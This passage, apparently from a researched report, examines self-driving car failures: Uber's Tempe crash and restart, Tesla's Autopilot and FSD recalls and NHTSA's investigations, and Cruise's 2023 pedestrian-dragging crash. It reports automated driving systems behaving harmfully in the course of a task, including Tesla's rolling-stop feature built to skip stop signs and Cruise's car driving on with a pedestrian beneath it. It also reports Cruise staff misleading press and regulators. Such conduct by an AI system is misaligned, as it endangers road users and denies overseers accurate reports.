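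Uber was thus relying on a single operator to compensate for gaps in its software, which worked well enough that the operator stopped paying attention. Uber had footage that could have shown this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Together, these weaknesses led to Herzberg's death. If the software had kept her past positions, it might have predicted her path in time. If Volvo's braking had been on, it would probably have stopped the car or slowed it sharply. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Uber had a practical reason for most of these decisions, but nobody there was responsible for assessing their combined risk.

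### The halt, Arizona and the other companies

Within a day of the crash, Uber stopped all its self-driving tests on public roads, which it had been running in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. On March 26, after Uber had already stopped testing, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its right to test in the state. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

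The company never resumed testing in Tempe. It closed the center on May 23 and dismissed Vasquez and its other employees there on June 1, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

Toyota and Nvidia suspended their public-road tests in the days after the crash. So did nuTonomy, a self-driving start-up, after the city of Boston asked it to stop. All three later resumed. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, kept its cars on the road.

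Uber cooperated closely with the NTSB. It gave investigators the data from the trip and replayed what the sensors had recorded. NTSB staff told Uber about safety problems during the investigation rather than waiting for the final report, and Uber acted on some of them. By contrast, Tesla and the NTSB fell out that spring over Walter Huang's death.

Uber also carried out an internal review and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture. The internal reviewers recommended an independent automatic braking system, a feature the Volvo had come with. They also told Uber to require software to pass its offline and track tests consistently before it went on the road. The word "consistently" suggests that Uber had sometimes put software on the road that had not passed.

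### The restart in Pittsburgh

Uber resumed public-road testing on December 20, 2018, ten days after The Information published Miller's email. It limited the cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. Every car again had two people in it, as Miller had proposed, and Uber did not carry passengers.

The changes to the software addressed the failures in Tempe directly:

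- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed.
- It allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
- It no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and it braked even when it could only make a collision less severe.
- Braking could build up four times as fast, so the car could reach its old maximum in about a third of a second.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on.

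Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the particular faults that led to her death. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had spent months studying, so the result cannot show how the software would handle situations they had not anticipated.

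Uber also reported that its cars did not brake for more false alarms after it removed the delay. If so, it had avoided the trade-off that had justified the delay, at least at 25 mph. A car at 45 mph has to detect hazards from much farther away, which makes mistakes more likely.

Uber also changed how it managed its operators. A new camera system detected when an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also made operators sign the phone policy separately, which had previously been part of a longer booklet. The camera was probably more important than the signed policy, because spoken or written promises not to use a phone had not worked before.

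Pennsylvania also changed its approach in July 2018, when it published testing guidance that state officials said was significantly influenced by the Tempe crash. To test above 25 mph under the state's voluntary permit, companies had to put a second person in the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. Uber obtained a permit. Arizona did not change its rules, so when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, another company could still test there as Uber had.

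### The NTSB's verdict on Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

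Visual Expert, a website on human perception and error, objected that if complacency is a predictable result of the job, the NTSB should not have named Vasquez as the probable cause and the organizations that created the conditions as only contributors. The NTSB's own finding that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures supports the objection. Vasquez still chose to stream a program against company rules, and most of Uber's operators had not been involved in a fatal crash, but replacing her would not have removed the danger.

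The NTSB supported its criticism of Uber's safety culture with specific evidence. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees and a technical team working on system safety, but no operational safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for managing the risks of road testing. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. After the crash, a supervisor went straight to the scene but never asked Vasquez to take the required test. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but it cited the missing test as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

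After the crash, Uber created a safety department independent of the teams developing and testing the cars. It hired people with long experience in safety management to run the department and moved operator training into it. It also gave every employee a way to report a concern and request that testing stop. Before the crash, Miller had sent his concerns to the executives running the program, and the program had continued.

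The NTSB gave Uber cautious credit, saying that the combination of its plans and its new supervision of operators "begins to address" the problems. Its only recommendation to the company was to finish building a safety management system, a formal process for identifying risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber had told investigators in May 2019 that this would take four to five years.

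The new arrangements had also been tested very little. When the NTSB completed its report, almost a year after the restart, Uber was still driving around the one-mile loop. Staying there was prudent, but driving slowly around the same few streets could not show whether the company would keep its safeguards once it had reasons to expand. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information about its cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

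Most of the NTSB's recommendations were for other organizations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars, and to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Those assessments were voluntary at the time, and NHTSA published no evaluations of them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona not to allow a company to test until it had explained how it would deal with inattentive operators.

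### The prosecution and the sale

In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Only she was criminally punished, though the NTSB had found failures throughout Uber's program.

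By then Uber no longer had a self-driving division. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in exchange for shares, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber sold the program about three years before it had expected to finish the safety management system the NTSB had asked for. General Motors also gave up on developing robotaxis when it stopped funding Cruise in 2024.

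## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving recalls, 2020 to 2024

Unlike Uber, which tested its software in its own cars with paid drivers, Tesla tested some of its software with customers. On October 20, 2020, it sent a small group of owners Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which extended Autosteer to city streets. FSD Beta was a Level 2 system like Autopilot, so Tesla didn't need a permit for it from California's DMV.

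A year later Tesla added a menu option that let owners ask to join, and the company scored applicants to decide whom to accept. The Drive reported that about 1,000 owners got FSD Beta in one week that October. Tesla recalled the software three times in 16 months, and the number of cars covered rose roughly thirtyfold, from 11,728 in late October 2021 to 53,822 in January 2022 and 362,758 in February 2023. The last figure included cars that had yet to install the software.

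In October 2021, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about limits on what FSD Beta drivers could disclose about safety problems, according to InsideEVs. Participants had reportedly signed nondisclosure agreements. Some drivers posted videos of the software's mistakes anyway, but such agreements can prevent people outside the company from learning about most of them.

### When a software update is a recall

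In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot because of 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The next month, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some cars an update that detected flashing emergency lights in the dark, alerted the driver and changed the car's speed.

On October 12, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever it sends out an update that mitigates an unreasonable safety risk. The agency asked which incidents had prompted Tesla's update and whether it would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. If Tesla did not intend to file, the agency asked for its technical or legal reasons. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics'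 *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

Whether the update would have prevented the crashes was an awkward question for Tesla, because a yes would make the old software look defective and a no would mean Tesla had not fixed the problem.

Owners get the same software whether or not the company calls it a recall. But a recall puts the defect on the public record and requires the company to report every quarter on how many cars have the remedy. The law also bars a manufacturer from selling a new car with a reported defect until it has applied the remedy, as NHTSA reminded Tesla in 2022. That rule can leave new cars unsold for weeks when a part is faulty, but it is a small burden when the remedy is software. In December 2023, Tesla started loading the remedy for its largest Autopilot recall into new cars five days before it filed the report.

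### The false-braking update, October 2021

Late on Saturday, October 23, eleven days after NHTSA's letter, Tesla released an FSD Beta update with a regression. By the next morning, owners were reporting that their cars had sounded collision warnings or braked for no reason (Tesla, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, 2021).

The fault involved two computer chips, one of which goes into a low-power state when the car is on standby. With the new software, the chips could lose contact as the car left standby, and the neural networks that process video then ran irregularly. The networks sometimes gave nearby vehicles a negative speed, as though those vehicles were moving backward, and this triggered the emergency braking system.

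Within hours, Tesla canceled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. Its engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and tested a correction overnight. On Monday morning they began sending it out and switching the safety features back on. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a recall. When it filed the report that Friday, all but 17 of the affected cars had the corrected software. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes.

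Incremental deployment worked about as well as it can here. Only a limited group had the update, and Tesla heard about the fault within a day and could undo the change remotely. But Tesla's own testing had missed the fault, so customers found it, and some of them drove without automatic emergency braking for up to a day. The fault was also easy for untrained drivers to notice, because the car chimed and braked for no reason.

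Tesla may have filed quickly partly because of the letter it had just received. A month earlier, it had sent out the emergency lights update without a recall, but this time it filed one even though it had already fixed the fault.

NHTSA took far longer to resolve complaints about unexpected braking in a much larger group of Teslas. It opened a preliminary evaluation covering 695,000 cars in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The evaluation ran years past the agency's eight-month target.

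### The rolling stop, 2020 to 2022

The first version of FSD Beta had a feature that Tesla called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it:

1. The owner had enabled it in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was traveling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
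5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. It had enough visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop. Tesla said it knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports connected with the feature in the 15 months it was available.

The fourth and fifth conditions are weak because they depend on what the car detected. A full stop gives the car time to detect a pedestrian its cameras missed at first, and gives the pedestrian time to notice the car. A rolling stop removes that protection when the car has detected no one, even though it may have missed someone. The feature also broke a traffic law that other people at the intersection were relying on.

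Tesla's engineers had written this behavior into the software, down to the tenth of a mile per hour, which makes it a clear case of misaligned behavior. Collecting more data would probably not have exposed the problem, because the cars were doing what Tesla wanted and there was no error to log. Owners who had turned the feature on had little reason to complain, so someone had to object to the goal itself.

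NHTSA met with Tesla about FSD Beta's "rolling stop" feature on January 10 and January 19, 2022. On January 20, Tesla decided to disable the feature, starting with an update due in early February. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla's notice to owners, said the company had "proactively" issued the recall. That is hard to accept because, by Tesla's own chronology, it decided to disable the feature only after both meetings with NHTSA.

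### Intersections and speed limits, February 2023

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on February 7, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covered every car that had FSD Beta or was about to get it. Fortune (2023) called it the most serious action yet against the company.

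According to Tesla's report, the software could do the following before some drivers stepped in:

- drive through certain intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for some time;
- fail to stay still for long enough at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there;
- handle changes in the speed limit badly, because of the signs it detected or because of a setting that let drivers choose a speed relative to the limit;
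- go straight on from certain lanes marked for turning only.

On the second point, Tesla referred to the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position". According to Fortune, NHTSA said the car did not come to a complete stop.

The agency was again objecting to how Tesla's cars behaved at stop signs, a year after Tesla had disabled the rolling stop. The earlier remedy may still have worked, because the 2022 behavior came from a feature that Tesla could switch off, and the new behavior may have come from somewhere else in the software. Tesla had explained the causes of both previous recalls in detail, but this time it left the entry for the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars misread the intersections, put too much weight on keeping moving, or followed a rule that someone at Tesla had chosen.

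Tesla was just as vague about the remedy, promising an update in the coming weeks that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers" without saying how much improvement would be enough. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related to the problem and knew of no injuries or deaths. NHTSA has kept investigating Full Self-Driving since then, and in March 2026 it upgraded one case to an engineering analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

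### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA (2024) associates the February 2023 recall with its main Autopilot case. That case began with the 11 emergency vehicle incidents, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. By then the agency was asking more broadly whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers paying attention. It closed the case on April 25, 2024, after 32 months in which Tesla kept selling cars with Autopilot.

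NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators used video, data logs and the cars' crash recorders to study 446 of them in detail, most of which happened between 2018 and August 2022. The other 510 came from the following year's reports under the Standing General Order, and for many of those the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts.

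NHTSA's investigators set aside 489 of the crashes. In 165, another vehicle was at fault, in 131 there was too little data to judge, and 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. Another 37 were classed as "other". The remaining 75 were FSD Beta crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA counted 15 of those up to August 2022 and 60 in the following year, while Tesla was giving the software to many more owners.

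The 467 crashes that remained fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| The driver canceled Autosteer, apparently by accident, while the cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

Fourteen people died in the frontal crashes. NHTSA reviewed 29 fatal crashes but counted only the 13 in the table. It excluded those in which Autopilot was off, another driver was to blame or there was too little evidence, so its count is conservative in that respect.

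For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds, which is usually enough to brake or change lanes. The hazard appeared less than two seconds before impact in only eight crashes.

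Most drivers did not use that time to brake or steer. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA now had many crashes that supported the NTSB's 2017 warning about relying on hands on the wheel as a measure of attention.

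In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. Joshua Brown and Jeremy Banner had died in similar crashes. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the truck in the Virginia crash, and could have avoided the child in North Carolina or at least slowed down before the impact.

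### Strong steering, weak supervision

Autopilot's design contributed to the crashes in which drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept the car moving at speed, so if the driver didn't notice, nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

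NHTSA tested comparable systems from other manufacturers, which paused lane centering when the driver steered and resumed it afterward. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then shut Autosteer off, so a driver who made a small correction had to turn it back on. NHTSA thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control, and noted that other companies used words such as "assist" and "team".

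NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing "a weak driver engagement system with Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot could steer on many kinds of road with only loose checks on the driver. This might have been tolerable if Tesla had either made the checks strict or limited Autopilot to roads where little can go wrong. In its closing summary, the agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

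NHTSA did not compare its crash counts with miles driven, so its analysis can't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Inattentive drivers will also be more common in a set of crashes than in a set of ordinary trips. But the timings are good evidence for NHTSA's claim that Autopilot's design led to misuse Tesla could have foreseen and to crashes an attentive driver would have avoided. That claim does not depend on Autopilot being worse than ordinary driving.

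### The crashes Tesla did not know about

Tesla defended Autopilot with its own crash figures. In the last quarter of 2022, it recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot technology in use and one per 1.4 million miles without it, according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*.

NHTSA found large gaps in the data behind such figures. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has a cellular connection and the impact hasn't damaged the antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an explosive charge, such as those that inflate air bags or tighten seat belts. NHTSA estimated from 2021 data that air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police report. Its investigators found crashes with Autopilot on, including severe ones, for which the cars had sent Tesla no data.

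This weakens the argument that Tesla looks worse than its rivals because it hears about more of its crashes. NHTSA accepted that argument only in part, saying the difference in data did not fully explain the difference in crash reports. It based its finding on how the crashes happened rather than how many there were.

The gaps in Tesla's crash data also weaken the case for monitoring a fleet and fixing problems as they appear. Tesla could collect driving data from more than two million cars, but that data still left out most crashes that did not set off an air bag.

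### The December 2023 remedy

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. Tesla decided on December 5 to issue a recall and filed it a week later as Recall 23V838. The recall covered all 2,031,220 cars that Tesla had built with Autosteer for the US market up to December 7.

As in February, Tesla wrote that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the case. Yet in the same report it admitted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA later quoted this as Tesla's own conclusion and said its findings agreed. Tesla's disagreement still matters because a company that disputes a problem has less reason to look hard for an effective remedy.

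The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realizing it | An option to turn Autopilot on with a single pull; canceling the steering then cancels the cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic lights and signs | Drivers can still use it there |
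| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after they turn it on | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore the road | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Applies only after repeated lapses |
| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

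The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The second change was a half measure, because Tesla chose instead to watch drivers more closely on ordinary roads. The third change was aimed at crashes like that of Banner, who had turned on Autosteer less than ten seconds before he died.

None of the five parts dealt with loss of grip on wet roads, although those crashes made up almost a third of the 467.

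Tesla delivered the remedy quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 1,821,966 cars had it in the first quarterly count, about 90% of the total, and 2,007,492 had it by the end of 2025. A recall that required a workshop visit probably would not have reached so many cars so quickly. But the count only records which cars have the software, including those whose owners never turned on the optional part, and doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

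### The recall query

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the same day. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the recall remedy. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip, and five followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer, so all three crash patterns had continued. NHTSA had no reports of injuries in these 20 crashes.

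The 20 crashes in a little over four months show that the remedy did not end the problem, but they don't show that it had no effect. Over the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or about 18 a month. The two figures aren't comparable, because the later count was preliminary and many cars spent part of the period without the remedy.

NHTSA's tests are more informative. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with the remedy and cars without it. If that result holds up, the remedy did little to make warnings come sooner in cars whose camera is missing or blocked. Those cars still use the steering wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention, and the drivers in NHTSA's crash analysis had passed that check.

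The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy was optional. Owners of recalled cars had to find a setting in a menu and turn it on to get the protection against accidental cancellation, and they could turn it off just as easily, even while driving. The drivers most likely to turn it on are those who read about their car's safety settings, and they probably aren't the ones who most need it.

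NHTSA also objected that Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, which the five-part remedy had left out, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall. It asked why the recall hadn't included the updates and whether Tesla would file a recall for them, much as it had asked about the emergency lights update in 2021.

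In a letter of May 6, 2024, the agency asked Tesla for data that could show whether the remedy worked. It requested the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, the number of warnings drivers had received, the number of drivers who had turned on the optional setting, and the number of suspensions each car had received. For individual parts of the remedy, it asked whether Tesla had ever estimated how many crashes the change would prevent, and whether it had tested the change on people.

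NHTSA has not published an answer. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party copy of the agency's list, still showed the query as open in April 2026, and no closure or upgrade was known as of early December 2026. By then the query was more than two and a half years old, compared with a target of eight months.

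## Cruise's growth, the San Francisco dragging and the closure, 2022 to 2024

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet, badly injuring her. Cruise ran its robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, so it could not blame the car's driver for being inattentive, as Tesla had. Its leaders spent the next day making sure people knew that a human driver in another car had hit her first, and said much less about what their own car had done.

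### From night rides to the whole city

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. Cruise began giving driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022, at first only late at night and on selected streets. In September 2022 it obtained permits for Phoenix and began working toward a service in Austin, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise was also looking at Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

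In San Francisco, Cruise's cars mostly caused trouble by stopping. A car that could not work out how to proceed would stop, sometimes in a traffic lane, and wait for help. By August 2023, the city's fire department had counted more than 50 times that year when Cruise or Waymo robotaxis had got in the way of its crews. Blocking a fire engine does not lead to a federal crash report, so the best evidence came from the fire department's records.

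San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded, and then to let them expand incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC to reverse* (2023). On August 10, 2023, the CPUC instead voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour, anywhere in the city.

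The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. A headline in Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis* called the episode a "fiasco". Cruise said its staff could not reach the cars because a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. On August 17, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The passenger went to the hospital. Cruise said that the engine had been in the oncoming lane and that its car had identified the engine but could not avoid it.

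The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, eight days after another state agency had removed most of the limits on Cruise's service. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

Cruise still wanted to grow when the crash happened on the night of October 2. Its executives were due to meet the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, the next day to discuss running more cars in San Francisco.

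### The collision at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars crossed. A woman was walking across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

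Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyze what its car did next. The software had correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and had been tracking her for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. But it had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, and it tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began to brake and steer half a second after she landed, which slowed it from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph.

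Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. By Exponent's own figures, the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her would therefore have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking, so one who responded at the fast end of Exponent's range might have stopped in time.

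A former self-driving car executive made a similar point to Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the two investigations, guessing that most people who noticed a crash in the next lane would stop completely. The Cruise car sped up slightly instead. Many drivers would still have hit the woman, so the first impact is weak evidence against the software. The dragging is much stronger evidence, because Exponent also found that an alert driver who had felt the impact would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

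### How pulling over caused a second injury

When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software estimated how serious it was and chose how to stop. The car made an emergency stop after a serious collision, but after a less serious one it could pull over to the side of the road, out of traffic, which Cruise called an "outermost lane stop". California requires an automated car to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it can't continue driving. A car parked at the curb usually presents less risk than one stopped in a traffic lane, so pulling over makes sense after a minor collision.

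The software estimated how serious the collision was partly from where the car had been struck, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the woman was lying mostly out of view of the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it, recorded a side impact, and directed the car to pull over.

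The car was already in the outermost lane, so it might have stayed where it was even after this mistake. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again with the woman underneath less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

The car reached 7.7 mph as it dragged the woman. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as an equipment fault. According to Luu's notes, the wheel was spinning on her leg. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel as far as 100 feet to look for a place to pull over.

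Much of this was a failure of perception. The software misjudged the pedestrian's position and responded badly when it had little information about where she was. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have fixed this. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it made no difference that the car had stopped classifying her as one. The crash differs in this respect from Uber's in Tempe.

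The car had just hit something that might be a person, and it was not tracking that person's position, but it prioritized clearing the lane over staying still. That counts as misaligned behavior because almost anyone would reject that priority in that situation. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's discussion of the pullover rules before publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise's engineers had ever considered that a person could be under the car.

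The complaints from San Francisco would not have alerted them either. The city complained mostly about cars that stayed in the way, which is a reason to make cars move over. There is no evidence that Cruise wrote the pullover rules in response, but adjusting the software to satisfy those critics could have made this crash more likely. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

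### The night of October 2

Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff knew and what they told people. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

A Cruise contractor who went to the scene that night saw blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photos and videos, which were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel could not establish whether any of them looked at his photos or videos.

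The company focused mostly on news coverage. Early stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Executives in an online "war room" wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning", and planned how to show the video to reporters.

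At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement about the Nissan's part in the crash. Its communications staff also wrote, in a line drafted for reporters, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that this was misleading.

A 45-second video of the whole incident was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's computers did not notify anyone until they had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, concluded from remote assistance center data that the car had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping, and he reported this in the war room's chat channel at 3:45 a.m. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car at the time, Wood replied, "I believe so."

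Seventy-seven people were in the channel. By 7 a.m. Cruise had discussed the dragging at two meetings, attended by 109 named people and others in five conference rooms. During the first meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged Vogt and other leaders that the car had moved again. Vogt replied by suggesting that Cruise simulate what one of its cars would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful."

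### The statement to the press

At the second meeting, Cruise's leaders considered correcting the public statement and decided not to. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Aaron McLear, the vice president for communications, later wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

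Cruise's staff, however, kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon and showing them a video that ended at the moment of impact. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of the line. When a Forbes reporter asked on October 5 whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise decided not to answer, to avoid starting another round of stories. Forbes published the dragging claim the next day, attributing it to a local politician. Cruise did not drop the "complete stop" line until October 13, when a lawyer objected to it.

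Early in the afternoon of October 3, Cruise engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West said the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise closed the war room that evening.

The crash required an unusual chain of events, but Cruise knew by then that its car had done what the software prescribed for a minor collision. Another car would therefore do the same in similar circumstances. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three more weeks, whereas Uber had stopped all its tests within a day of the Tempe crash.

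### What each agency heard

Cruise planned to play the full video for its regulators and wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". Wood played it from his home computer over a bad internet connection, and nobody described the dragging aloud.

| October 3 | Audience | What Cruise showed or said |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | An adviser to San Francisco's mayor | Played the full video twice, with connection problems; did not mention the dragging |
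| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Played a video that kept freezing or blacking out and did not show the dragging; sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Played the full video, according to most of the Cruise employees there; the DMV says it ended at the first stop |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | Described the crash by phone without the dragging; Cruise says it offered to show the video, and the CPUC analyst says it did not |
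| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Filed a written crash report without the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Played the full video several times without problems; confirmed the dragging when officials asked |

The last meeting shows how much the connection mattered. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call had never seen the full video before, and one compared the moment the car moved again to a "jolt of lightning".

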